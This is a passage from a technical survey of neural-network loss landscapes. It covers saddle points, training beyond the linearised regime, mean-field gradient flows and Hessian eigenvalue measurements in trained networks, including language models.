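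As Bai and Lee point out, this compares two upper bounds, and the linearised regime might do better than its bound. The comparison is firmer for the target x₁x₂ with inputs of ±1, which is the exclusive-or of two coordinates. Earlier work proved that the linearised regime needs on the order of d² examples to learn a noisy version of this target. The quadratic model needs about d/ε². For d = 1,000, the linearised regime needs on the order of a million examples and the quadratic model about 1,000/ε².

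Other random multipliers can cancel all terms below order k. This can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of up to d^(k−1), but the landscape theorem covers only k = 2. For k ≥ 3, the Hessian of the k-th-order term is zero when all movements are zero, which is the same problem as with cubic activations.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning*, trained a model that keeps only the second-order term. This model's second-order critical points are good at a width of about B⁴/ε, or 6 × 10¹⁰ for the value of B above. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁷ neurons therefore serve to keep the real network close to its quadratic model.

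Chen and colleagues also replaced the input with the rescaled outputs of a fixed random layer. For sums of a few terms (β·x)^p with p ≥ 4, this reduces the number of examples needed from about d^(p−1) to d^⌈p/2⌉. With d = 100 and p = 6, the number falls from about ten billion to a million. The fixed layer does not help in the linearised regime, which still needs at least on the order of d^p examples.

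### Using the first-order term as well

Removing the first-order term weakens the guarantee for general polynomials. The quadratic model is good at polynomials that depend on a few directions, but its bound grows with the square of the number of directions, and a general polynomial depends on many. The linearised regime handles general polynomials of low degree as well as any method can.

Nichani, Bai and Lee (2022), in *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime*, use both the linear and quadratic terms of the expansion. The target function is an arbitrary polynomial of degree at most k plus R terms of the form α(β·x)^(k+1), and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. Noisy gradient descent on a two-layer network learns this target to accuracy ε from about d^k/ε² examples, times a polynomial in R. The linearised regime needs at least on the order of d^(k+1) examples. For d = 1,000,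 k = 1 and ε = 0.1, these rates give 100,000 and one million examples respectively, ignoring constants and the factor in R.

With between d^k and d^(k+1) examples, the linearised model first learns the part of the target of degree at most k, then uses its remaining degrees of freedom to memorise the rest of each training label, leaving nothing for the second-order term to learn. Nichani and colleagues therefore sort the directions in weight space by how much moving along them changes the first-order output on a typical input.

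- About d^k directions have a large effect. They can represent any polynomial of degree at most k.
- A second group has a medium effect. Large movements along these directions ruin predictions on new inputs.
- The remaining directions have a small effect. The mean squared change in the first-order output is about 1/m times the squared distance moved, so the weights can move far along them.

The sorting depends only on the starting weights and the input distribution, so it needs no labels. The regulariser has four parts. One penalises the first-order output that all directions outside the first group produce on the training examples, which prevents memorisation. Another penalises the same output over the whole input distribution, which limits movement in the second group. The third limits the size of the first group's output, and the fourth is Bai and Lee's penalty on large movements.

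#### Why the regulariser makes the landscape benign

Suppose W* has low loss, and its output consists of a first-order part from the first group of directions and a second-order part. The gradient gives a way to improve the first-order part, and the curvature along W* with random signs gives a way to improve the second-order part. To combine the two, the proof needs a direction along which the derivative of the output equals twice the current output.

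The derivative of the second-order output along W is twice that output, because the output is quadratic in W. The derivative of the first-order output along W is only equal to that output, so the proof adds the part of W in the first group to the direction of movement, which doubles the first-order output from that group. First-order output from other directions is not doubled, and this mismatch could hide a descent direction, but the penalty on the training examples keeps it small. Convexity of the loss then implies that any near-critical point with a loss well above that of W* has a direction of negative curvature.

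The random signs that Bai and Lee need during training now appear only in the proof, and the algorithm is ordinary gradient descent with Gaussian noise on the regularised loss. Nichani and colleagues also check the conditions of the escape theorem. The fourth penalty makes the curvature unbounded, so they first prove that the weights stay inside a ball and then apply the theorem there. The number of steps is polynomial in the width.

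The width must be at least of order n⁴d^(26(k+1)/3)/ε^(22/3). In the example with 100,000 examples, this is about 10⁷⁹ neurons.

Nichani and colleagues used much smaller networks in their experiments. They trained the sum of the first two terms of the expansion at width 10,000 on 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each. The target was a linear function plus a single square. Every run fitted the training data almost perfectly. The test error was about 0.6 with little or no penalty on memorisation and about 0.2 with a strong one. The runs did well without the penalty on the second group of directions, and they suspect that noise in training has the same effect as that penalty.

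Ordinary two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent also learned a general quadratic plus a sparse cubic, with a sample size that grew roughly as d². This matches the theorem's rate for k = 2, although these runs used neither the noise nor the regulariser.

### Fewer neurons: tensor decomposition

The widths in these theorems are enormous because the proofs need the network to stay close to its expansion. *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler problem in which the weights can move far from their initial values. The target is a tensor, an l-way array of numbers with l ≥ 3, that is a sum of r terms c·u⊗u⊗⋯⊗u, where u is a vector of length d. The model fits the whole array with m ≥ r terms of the same kind under the squared loss. For l = 3, this is the array that a network with cubic activations computes.

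The linearised regime fails here unless m is at least on the order of d^(l−1), even if the target has a single term. If each vector moves only slightly, the reachable changes form a linear space of dimension at most dm. Symmetric l-way arrays form a space of dimension about d^l/l!, and a random target has a large part outside the reachable space unless the two dimensions are comparable. For d = 100 and l = 3, the space of symmetric arrays has 171,700 dimensions, so covering it takes at least 1,717 terms, although one term would fit a single-term target exactly.

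Starting from small vectors avoids the linearised regime but meets another obstacle. Zero is a saddle of order l, so its Hessian is zero and gradient descent leaves it very slowly, as in a deep linear network. Wang and colleagues change the parameters to remove this saddle. They write each term as

a·‖u‖²·(û⊗û⊗⋯⊗û),

where a is 1 or −1 and û is u scaled to length 1. The size of a term now grows as the square of ‖u‖, as with squared activations, instead of as ‖u‖^l. Near zero, the length of u therefore grows like the weights in a two-layer chain instead of an l-layer one, which makes the escape time logarithmic in the starting length.

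The loss can still have a spurious local minimum however many terms the student has. Wang and colleagues construct targets for which this happens, both with the original parameters and with the new ones. In their construction for the original parameters, all of the student's terms are identical. The loss stays constant if one copy shrinks to zero while another grows to compensate, and a new term in a missing direction then lowers it. This is the same escape route as splitting a neuron and letting one copy's share go to zero.

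The algorithm is designed to take this route. It trains in rounds, each of which starts by replacing the smallest term with a tiny random one. If the new term points in a useful direction, it grows exponentially until the loss falls. Each round lowers the loss by an amount of order ε⁴/r^(2l), up to logarithms, with probability at least 1/6. A failed round can raise the loss, but by less than that amount if m is large enough.

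The required width is of order r^(2.5l) log(d/ε)/ε⁵. It depends only logarithmically on d because the useful directions lie in the r-dimensional space that the target's vectors span. A random vector's overlap with the remaining error is about r^(−l/2) if only its part in that space counts, compared with d^(−l/2) in the full space. For r = 2, l = 3 and d = 100, these overlaps are about 0.35 and 0.001. The proof shows that the terms hardly grow outside that space.

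At ε = 0.1, r = 2 and l = 3, the width bound is about 1.8 × 10⁷, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is below the d² of the linearised regime only if d exceeds about 4,000. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm has access to the whole target array, so it doesn't bound the number of training examples a network would need.

### From saddles to the training path

Like the saddle argument, later theorems about what networks learn often rely on the existence of a good network W*. They differ in how they show that training makes progress towards it.

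Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, study a three-layer ReLU network with a skip connection around its second hidden layer. The target is F(x) + α·G(F(x)), a simple function plus a small, more complicated function of it. They still construct weights W* near the random start that nearly reproduce the target, but they need no curvature. Instead they show that at every step of SGD

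⟨gradient, W − W*⟩ ≥ ½(error)² − a small remainder.

Each step therefore moves W closer to W* on average while the error is large. Summing the inequality over the run bounds the average error, as in convex optimisation. The algorithm is plain SGD, with no random signs, added noise or regulariser, and the inputs can have any distribution.

The remainder, which is of order α⁴, limits the accuracy. For α = 0.1, the squared error stops near 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for a network that learns only F. If F consists of two linear functions of d inputs and G has degree 10, SGD needs about d/α⁸ examples to reach the smaller error. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this with about d¹⁰ for earlier methods, including the three-layer theorem based on saddles. With d = 100 and α = 0.1, SGD needs about 10¹⁰ examples and the earlier methods need about 10²⁰.

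*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) removed this limit on accuracy and extended the approach to deeper networks with squared activations and skip connections. A variant of SGD learns targets of the same form to any accuracy ε in time polynomial in d/ε. The number of layers may grow with d, but more slowly than log log d, which is about 2.6 when d is a million. Each layer of the target must also contribute much less to the output than the one before it.

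Allen-Zhu and Li's main result is about the path of training. While the lower layers train alone, they pick up errors from fitting to what only higher layers can represent. Once the higher layers learn their part, the lower layers correct these errors. Other networks can have an equally low loss with the wrong features, and the proof shows that SGD avoids them. A condition on the loss at second-order critical points could not distinguish those networks from the ones SGD finds.

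In *Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models*, Zhou (2024) proves that two-layer networks learning from a teacher have a benign landscape once the loss is below a threshold. The proof bounds the gradient from below, which rules out saddle points in that region. Showing that training reaches the region takes a separate argument. One proof analyses a first gradient step, then a stage that reduces the loss, and then applies the local result with weight decay. For a three-layer network, Zhou follows the training path from the start and shows that the lower layer learns its features first.

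Some analyses cover only the first few steps of gradient descent. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) compares one and two gradient steps on the hidden weights, in networks where the number of neurons grows in proportion to the input dimension. In this setting, networks with untrained hidden weights learn only the linear part of the target, so any nonlinear part the network learns must come from those steps.

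Proofs that follow the path of gradient descent usually apply only to a particular kind of target. Yang and Li (2026) note in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* that one 2024 theorem covers only the exclusive-or function and another covers only targets that depend on a single direction.

Yang and Li treat general polynomials of degree k on the sphere, without a saddle argument. They add extra features to a wide ReLU network and project its training onto the directions that represent low-degree polynomials. For a squared error ε of at most about d^(−k), they need about d^k/ε examples, whereas by their account Nichani and colleagues need d^k/ε². With d = 100, k = 2 and ε = 0.0001, that is 10⁸ instead of 10¹². However, the trained network can still represent only functions that the linearised regime's kernel can represent.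 Yang and Li need fewer examples because they discard the kernel's high-degree directions, which is also the purpose of the penalty on memorisation in the work of Nichani and colleagues.

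## Infinitely wide networks

The width bounds in the last two sections are so large mainly because the proofs keep each neuron close to its starting weights. Dividing a two-layer network's output by its width m, instead of by √m, lets the neurons move much further:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x).

With this scaling, the output changes noticeably only if the neurons move by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. The output depends only on how the neurons' weights u = (a, w) are distributed, not on the order of the neurons. As m grows, this distribution approaches a probability distribution μ, and the output approaches the average of aσ(w·x) over μ.

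This average is linear in μ. For example, an equal mixture of two distributions gives the mean of their outputs. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore also convex in μ, so the spurious minima of two-layer networks might seem to disappear in the infinite-width limit.

### Why training can still stall

Gradient descent cannot mix distributions of neurons freely because it moves each neuron continuously along its own gradient, whereas mixing removes neurons from one place and adds them in another.

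If the two-weight network from the first section has infinitely many hidden neurons, each with weights (u, v), its loss is ½(E[uv] − 1)², where E is the average over the neurons. When all neurons are at the origin, the loss is ½. Replacing a share t of them with neurons at (1, 1) lowers the loss to ½(1 − t)², which decreases as soon as t rises above 0. But the gradient of every neuron at the origin is zero, so gradient descent moves none of them.

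Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, describe this gap with a function F′(u), the rate at which the loss changes as neurons are added at u. For the squared loss without a penalty, F′(u) is the average over the data of the network's error times aσ(w·x). Training stops when the gradient of F′ is zero at every neuron, but the distribution is a global minimum only if F′ itself is zero at every neuron and not negative where there are none. In the example, F′(u, v) = −uv, which has zero gradient at the origin but equals −1 at (1, 1).

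Fixing a dense grid of neurons and training only their output weights makes the optimisation problem convex, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of weights per neuron. A grid with ten values for each of ten input weights has ten billion neurons.

### Chizat and Bach's theorem

Chizat and Bach prove that moving the neurons is enough under three main conditions:

1. **Homogeneity.** Multiplying a neuron's weights by λ > 0 multiplies its contribution to the output by λ². This holds for linear and ReLU neurons when both the input and output weights are trained.
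2. **Neurons in every direction.** The initial neurons must separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path between the spheres meets them. Neurons covering a whole sphere do this, but no finite set of neurons can.
3. **Convergence.** Gradient flow must converge to some distribution. The theorem assumes this and does not prove it.

The limit is then a global minimum. The theorem also needs the loss to be convex in the output and a technical regularity condition, which Chizat and Bach consider unimportant in practice. A second version covers bounded activations such as the sigmoid. In this version, only the output weight scales a neuron's contribution, and the network can start with all output weights at zero and input weights that fill the whole space.

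The proof shows that a limit which is not a global minimum would be unstable.

1. At any limit of the flow, F′ is zero at the neurons. If the limit is not a global minimum, F′ must therefore be negative in some other direction.
2. Take the set of directions where F′ is below a small negative number −η. While the distribution is close to the supposed limit, neurons at the edge of this set move inwards, so no neuron in the set leaves it.
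3. Because of homogeneity, a neuron in the set grows in length at least as fast as e^(ηt), however short it is at first. Its contribution to the output grows as the square of its length.
4. These contributions would soon carry the distribution away from the supposed limit, which is a contradiction.

The last two steps require some neurons to be in the set when the distribution comes close to the limit, which is why the initial neurons must cover all directions. Gradient flow deforms the initial surface of neurons continuously, and since a neuron's speed is at most proportional to its length, no neuron reaches the origin in finite time. The surface therefore still surrounds the origin at every finite time, so every direction contains a neuron.

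In the two-weight network, the flow fails if all neurons start on the line v = −u, because they stay on that line and shrink to the origin, where the loss is ½. If some share of the neurons starts elsewhere, their component along u = v grows until the loss reaches zero.

The theorem is consistent with the spurious minima that Zimmermann and colleagues found at every finite width. At those minima, no neuron points in a direction where F′ is negative, but an initial distribution that covers all directions always has neurons in such directions.

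The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, because the gradient of a ReLU neuron is discontinuous and the flow is not well defined. Chizat and Bach replace each input weight θ with its signed square θ|θ| and give each neuron a fixed output sign. This network can represent the same functions, and the theorem applies to it if the regularity condition holds.

#### No rate and no width

Chizat and Bach describe their result as non-quantitative. They prove that the loss approaches its minimum as width and training time both go to infinity, in either order, but they do not bound how large either must be. The number of neurons starting in a useful direction could be tiny, and the proof does not bound how long they take to grow.

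Their experiments on several synthetic problems suggest that slightly more neurons than the simplest solution needs can be enough. With a ReLU teacher of four neurons, training failed with 5 student neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. These runs used ordinary ReLU networks, trained by mini-batch SGD with initial weights on a small sphere. In a signal-recovery problem with five spikes, training failed with 6 particles but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

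### Saddles in the space of distributions

The loss of a network with three or more layers is usually not convex in the distribution of its neurons, so the argument above does not apply. *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points* (Yamamoto, Kim and Suzuki, 2025) extends the theory of strict saddles to this setting. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one distribution into another. Gradient flow under this distance is called a Wasserstein gradient flow, and each neuron in it follows its own gradient.

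A small change to the distribution is a vector field v, which moves the neuron at u to u + hv(u). The second-order change in the loss is ½h²⟨v, (H + H′)v⟩, where the inner product averages over the neurons. The two operators have different roles:

- H describes how moving one neuron changes the gradient at another.
- H′ describes how a neuron's gradient changes when that neuron alone moves and the errors stay fixed. For the input weights of a two-layer network, it is the inner Hessian from the section on split neurons.

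If the neurons at a stationary distribution have a density, the gradient is zero throughout the region they occupy, so its derivative is also zero and H′ vanishes. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore define a saddle as a stationary distribution at which H has a negative eigenvalue.

For a two-layer network with a convex loss, H has no negative eigenvalues, because it comes from the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Such networks therefore have no saddles of this kind, and the new theory matters only for non-convex problems.

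*Wasserstein Saddle-Free Newton* contains an example that can be solved by hand, slightly simplified here. Each neuron has one number, and the network rotates a two-dimensional input by the average of these numbers, an angle q. The target is the input's first coordinate, and the loss is 1 − cos q. At q = π the gradient is zero and the loss is 2. Shifting every neuron by the same amount h lowers the loss by about h²/2, while shifting half of them up and half down by h leaves it unchanged. The Hessian H therefore has one negative eigenvalue, −1, and all its other eigenvalues are zero.

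This example also shows why adding independent noise to each neuron is a poor way to escape the saddle. If each of m neurons receives independent noise of size s, the average q moves by only about s/√m, which is s/1000 for a million neurons. In the infinite limit q doesn't move at all, so the neurons must move together to escape.

### Noise shaped by the curvature

Yamamoto and colleagues add noise by drawing a random vector field from a Gaussian process with covariance H². Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the noise has standard deviation |λ|, so it is larger in more strongly curved directions and zero in flat ones. In the rotation example, this noise shifts all neurons by the same random amount. Noise of equal strength in every direction of an infinite-dimensional space would have infinite length, but this noise has finite length because the squared eigenvalues of H have a finite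 sum.

Their algorithm, perturbed Wasserstein gradient flow, adapts perturbed gradient descent. It takes two tolerances, ε for the gradient and δ for the curvature.

1. Follow the gradient flow until the gradient is at most ε.
2. Add the random vector field, scaled to a size of about δ^1.5 or δ³/ε, whichever is smaller.
3. Follow the flow for a time of about 1/δ. If the loss has not fallen by about δ³, return the distribution from before the noise.

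With high probability, the algorithm returns a distribution where the gradient is at most ε and H has no eigenvalue below −δ. If the initial loss is Δ above the minimum, this takes time Δ(1/ε² + 1/δ⁴), up to logarithmic factors. The 1/δ⁴ term arises because each escape lowers the loss by δ³ in time 1/δ. The same bound holds for the number of gradient descent steps. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 10⁴. The proof again compares two runs that differ only along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, as Jin and colleagues do in ordinary space.

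#### What the proof assumes

A bound on time does not by itself guarantee a low loss, so Yamamoto and colleagues also require the loss to be "strictly benign". This means that every distribution has a gradient above ε, has an eigenvalue of H below −δ, or lies within Wasserstein distance α of a global minimum. They give three candidate problems, including a three-layer network whose last layer is linear and always optimal. Their evidence that the network examples meet this condition depends on extra assumptions. For instance, the result for a matrix-decomposition problem requires non-negative outputs and a bounded distance to the target distribution, and they say only that this result suggests strict benignity.

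The smoothness conditions are also restrictive. One requires the size of H′ to be at most a constant times the size of the gradient at every distribution, which fails for the infinitely wide two-weight network. If the error is e, H′ has size |e|, but the gradient has size |e| times the root-mean-square length of the neurons, and that length can be arbitrarily small. When all neurons are at the origin, H is zero and the descent direction comes entirely from H′, so the definition does not count this point as a saddle.

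Another condition limits how much H′ can differ between neurons, for every way of pairing the neurons of two distributions. *Wasserstein Saddle-Free Newton* proves that this forces H′ to be the same at every neuron. If a distribution is paired with itself, except that a small share p of the neurons near x is matched with neurons near y, the root-mean-square distance between partners shrinks as √p. The largest difference in H′ stays the same, so it must be zero. In a network with trained output weights, the part of H′ for the input weights is proportional to the neuron's output weight, so it generally differs between neurons. The theorem therefore does not cover the network examples that motivate it.

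*Wasserstein Saddle-Free Newton* removes this condition. It requires H to be smooth everywhere but controls H′ only at distributions whose loss is at most slightly above the initial loss, and it needs a bound proportional to the gradient only where the gradient is small. It also lowers the bound on the number of steps to about Δ(1/ε^1.5 + 1/δ³), provided ε is at most of order δ², up to a logarithm. At δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each term falls from 10⁴ to 10³. The method escapes saddles faster because it divides the gradient by roughly the size of the curvature, which reduces one escape from about 1/δ steps to a number that grows only logarithmically.

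In a test problem with curvatures from −1/4 down to about −1/1,000, the median escape with this rescaling took at most a few dozen steps, while ordinary gradient descent went from needing tens of steps to tens of thousands. But each rescaled step requires more computation, and the paper does not claim a general advantage in running time.

The paper verifies its assumptions for five small models in which the loss depends on only a few averages over the neurons. In one, the network computes x₁ + qx₂, where q is an average over the neurons, and multiplies the result by an optimal output weight. The target is x₁ + x₂, so the loss is (q − 1)²/(2(1 + q²)). As q goes to infinity, the loss approaches ½ and its gradient and curvature approach zero, so the loss is not strictly benign everywhere. The guarantee holds if the initial loss is at most 0.1.

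#### Finitely many neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues run the algorithm by replacing the distribution with N neurons. The noise at the neurons is jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on every pair of neurons. In one experiment with 400 neurons of 25 weights each, the covariance matrix has 10⁸ entries.

The escape theorem does not cover networks with N neurons, because it requires a distribution with a density, which no finite network has. There is no bound on the error from using N neurons, and *Wasserstein Saddle-Free Newton* does not provide one either. At finite width, the noise also gives two neurons with identical weights the same displacement, so it cannot separate copies of a neuron. Separating copies is how extra neurons create a descent path out of some spurious minima.

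In the experiments, the loss fell faster with noise than without it, whether the noise was shaped by the curvature or equally strong in all directions. The curvature-shaped noise did better than the equal-strength noise on a loss from in-context learning (learning from examples in a transformer's input). On matrix decomposition the two were comparable, which Yamamoto and colleagues attribute to the small number of neurons.

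### Reaching polynomial width

The usual way to transfer a result from infinite to finite width is to compare the two networks during training. At the start, averages over m randomly drawn neurons differ from averages over the full distribution by about 1/√m. This gap can grow exponentially with training time. If it grows like e^t, training for time ln d multiplies it by d, while training for time d multiplies it by e^d. For d = 100, those factors are 100 and about 10⁴³. Proving that a polynomial width is enough therefore requires either fast training or a better bound on the gap.

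According to Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, some earlier work gave no bound on the number of steps, and one result with polynomially many steps required exponential width and added noise. They prove a result for a narrow class of targets with polynomial width, time and sample size, without added noise or a special regulariser.

The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the target is h(q·x), where q is an unknown unit vector and h is an unknown even polynomial of degree 4. The network has no biases, and its activation is also a polynomial of degree 4. All output weights equal 1/m, and training uses projected gradient flow, which keeps every weight vector at length 1.

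Let z be a neuron's overlap with q. In high dimensions, and if the neurons are spread evenly around q, the loss is approximately

½A(E[z²] − γ₂)² + ½B(E[z⁴] − γ₄)²,

where A and B depend on the activation, and γ₂ and γ₄ on the ratio of the target's coefficients to the activation's. The network fits the target when the averages of z² and z⁴ have the right values. This requires a spread of overlaps, because Mahankali and colleagues assume that γ₄ is at least 1.1γ₂², and if all neurons had the same z², E[z⁴] would equal E[z²]².

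Saddles also appear here. Suppose A = B = 1, γ₂ = 0.1 and γ₄ = 0.02. If every neuron has z² = 0.102, the gradient is zero but the loss is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A neuron with a slightly larger overlap then moves further up and one with a slightly smaller overlap moves down, so the neurons separate and the loss falls.

Mahankali and colleagues use a potential function, a quantity tracked along the flow, to show that training stays away from the saddles. The overlaps start at about 1/√d and first grow by repeated multiplication, as in the power method, so the whole flow takes a time of order log d. Over this time, the gap between the finite and infinite networks grows exponentially, which amounts to only a polynomial factor in d. A crude bound on that factor would be too large to be useful, so the proof compares the growth of the gap directly with the growth of the overlaps.

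With about d^3.1 examples, gradient flow reaches an error that no kernel method based on inner products of the inputs, including the linearised regime, can reach with far fewer than d⁴. For d = 100, that is about 1.6 million examples against 100 million, ignoring constants. The same guarantee holds for gradient descent with a polynomially small step size, because the flow runs for a short enough time that the discrete steps stay close to it.

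The theorem covers targets that depend on a single direction. It also requires γ₂ to be small, γ₄ to be at most a constant times γ₂², and the activation's coefficients of degrees 2 and 4 to be of similar size. The degree-4 approximation of ReLU satisfies the last condition, but the theorem does not cover ReLU itself.

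## What training runs show

The theorems so far assume very wide networks, simple targets or specially designed algorithms. Measurements on ordinary networks show how much saddles slow training and whether training ends near second-order critical points.

### The case that saddles slow training

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddles were a bigger obstacle to training than poor local minima, which researchers had long blamed when training stalled. They drew on a result from statistical physics about random Gaussian functions of many variables. At the critical points of such a function, the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues rises with the function's value, so a critical point far above the global minimum is almost certainly a saddle. As a rough illustration, if 100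 eigenvalues had independent random signs, the chance that all were positive would be about 10⁻³⁰.

A network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues checked the pattern on small networks. They shrank the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 10 × 10 pixels and used Newton's method to search for critical points, starting from weights visited during training and, for MNIST, also from random weights. The points they found lay along a rising curve, with a greater number of negative eigenvalues at higher error.

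Newton's method can find saddles because it moves towards them. It divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the eigenvalue, which on x₁² − x₂² takes every starting point to the saddle in one step. Dauphin and colleagues divided by the eigenvalue's absolute value instead, which on the same function sets x₁ to zero and doubles x₂. Their algorithm, saddle-free Newton, matched SGD on the smallest networks and beat it by a growing margin on larger ones.

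They also trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input) with seven hidden layers on full-size MNIST images. SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When they switched to an approximate saddle-free Newton method that used 500 directions at a time, the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. A recurrent network with 120 hidden units, trained to predict the next character of a text, also stalled under SGD and improved after the same switch.

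SGD had therefore stopped at points from which a lower loss could be reached. These points may not have been saddles, because saddle-free Newton also speeds up movement along directions of weak positive curvature, where SGD is slow too. However, on the recurrent network, Dauphin and colleagues also tried a damped Newton method that does not exploit negative curvature, and it helped little, which favours negative curvature as the reason SGD stopped.

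### Flat regions that look like critical points

Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, questioned whether such searches find critical points at all. A search that tries to make the gradient shorter can stop where the gradient is shorter than at neighbouring points but not zero. The function ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x, a simplified version of their example, has only one critical point, at x = −3. But a search can stop at x = √2, where the second derivative is zero and the slope is 3.3, less than on either side. The function still falls from 7.7 there to −33.75 at x = −3.

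Frye and colleagues call a point gradient-flat if multiplying the Hessian by the gradient gives zero. Over-parameterised networks should have many such points, because most of their Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero.

One study's version of Newton's method worked well on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known exactly. The study then tested the method on a non-linear autoencoder with two hidden layers, using 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Of 100 searches, 14 ended at likely critical points, 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and 58 ended at neither. By the study's measure, 99 of the searches passed through a point where at least half of the gradient lay in directions of zero curvature.

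When Frye and colleagues plotted the flattest points from each search, they got the same rising curve as Dauphin and colleagues, although most of these points were not critical. The likely critical points did not follow the curve. They had few negative eigenvalues and the same loss as a network with all weights at zero. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical, so their curve may describe flat regions instead of saddles. Frye and colleagues also found a spurious local minimum in an over-parameterised network trained on 50 randomly labelled images, so their results do not show that all minima are good.

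### Curvature along the training path

Researchers can avoid searching for critical points by measuring the Hessian at the weights that training reaches. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues computed exact Hessians of small networks with 10 to 70 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images until well after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. Negative eigenvalues remained at every width, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. The share of negative eigenvalues stayed the same as the networks grew. Similar exact calculations in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) show that the Hessian has very many eigenvalues near zero after training, and that adding hidden units adds more.

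As in the networks with squared activations, the Hessian has one part that is never negative and another that contains the errors on the training examples. Negative eigenvalues can come only from the second part, which shrinks as the fit improves. In the two-weight network at u = v = 1.05, the output is too high by 0.1025, and the curvature along (1, −1) is −0.1025. Halving the error halves the negative curvature. This point has a negative eigenvalue but is not a saddle, because the gradient there is not zero. It lies beside the valley of global minima.

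*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports that the sum of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues changed linearly with the training loss in a trained network.

For larger networks, the Hessian's eigenvalues have to be estimated instead of computed exactly. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) estimated their distribution with the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian. They trained ResNet-32, a residual network with 460,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. After that, more than 99.99% of all eigenvalues were close to zero.

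When Ghorbani and colleagues finished training ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, the negative eigenvalues were nearly as large in total as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449 on their normalised scale). The sums of squares were 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones, compared with 0.025 and 0.179 on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that the difference arises because networks can fit small datasets perfectly but not ImageNet. This fits the two-part form of the Hessian, since a network that makes errors can still have negative curvature.

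These figures are comparable across studies only if the studies use the same cutoff, because estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a slightly negative eigenvalue from zero. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its absolute value is more than 0.1% of the largest positive eigenvalue.

The many near-zero eigenvalues also affect how separate the end points of training are. Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 images and then continued with batches of 32. The second stage raised accuracy by about 1%. The loss had no barrier along the straight line between the two end points, so both were in the same valley.

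### Negative curvature in language models

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured curvature in GPT-style language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They trained the models mostly on web text with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. The smallest eigenvalue of a single mini-batch's Hessian is too low on average, so they developed an estimate for the Hessian of the whole dataset. They also rescaled the Hessian to match the different step sizes AdamW uses for different weights.

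The smallest eigenvalue remained negative throughout training. After the first few per cent of each run, when the step size rises to its peak, this negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Changing the batch size and the step-size schedule did not remove the negative curvature.

Cai and colleagues then replaced the loss at a checkpoint with its second-order Taylor expansion and continued training on the expansion. The weights diverged at every step size, while real training from the same point stayed stable. The theory of strict saddles explains the divergence. For plain gradient descent with a step size of 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue, a curvature of −0.1λ multiplies the distance along its eigenvector by 1.2 per step, or by about 80 million in 100 steps. Real training shows no such growth, so the negative curvature must weaken or change direction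 before the weights have moved far.

Measurements on much larger models are less reliable. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, but with only ten Lanczos steps, because rounding errors produced false eigenvalues beyond that. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 steps. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026), also with ten steps, reports extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. The calculation used short passages from a public text collection, not the model's own training data, so it does not show that training stopped at a saddle. The paper calls its plot of the results "only indicative".

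### Does following negative curvature lower the loss?

Cai and colleagues did not test whether moving along these directions would have improved their models. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, ran this test on a much smaller network, a LeNet image classifier with 3.3 million weights. They trained it on MNIST with RMSProp, a relative of Adam, and at several stages calculated the Hessian's eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues. They moved the weights along each eigenvector, in the direction given by the gradient, and searched for the step size that lowered the loss most.

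The largest individual gains available were along directions of negative curvature. These stayed about the same throughout training, while gains along directions of positive curvature shrank, so RMSProp was not making full use of them. However, there were far more directions of positive curvature, and their total gains were larger.

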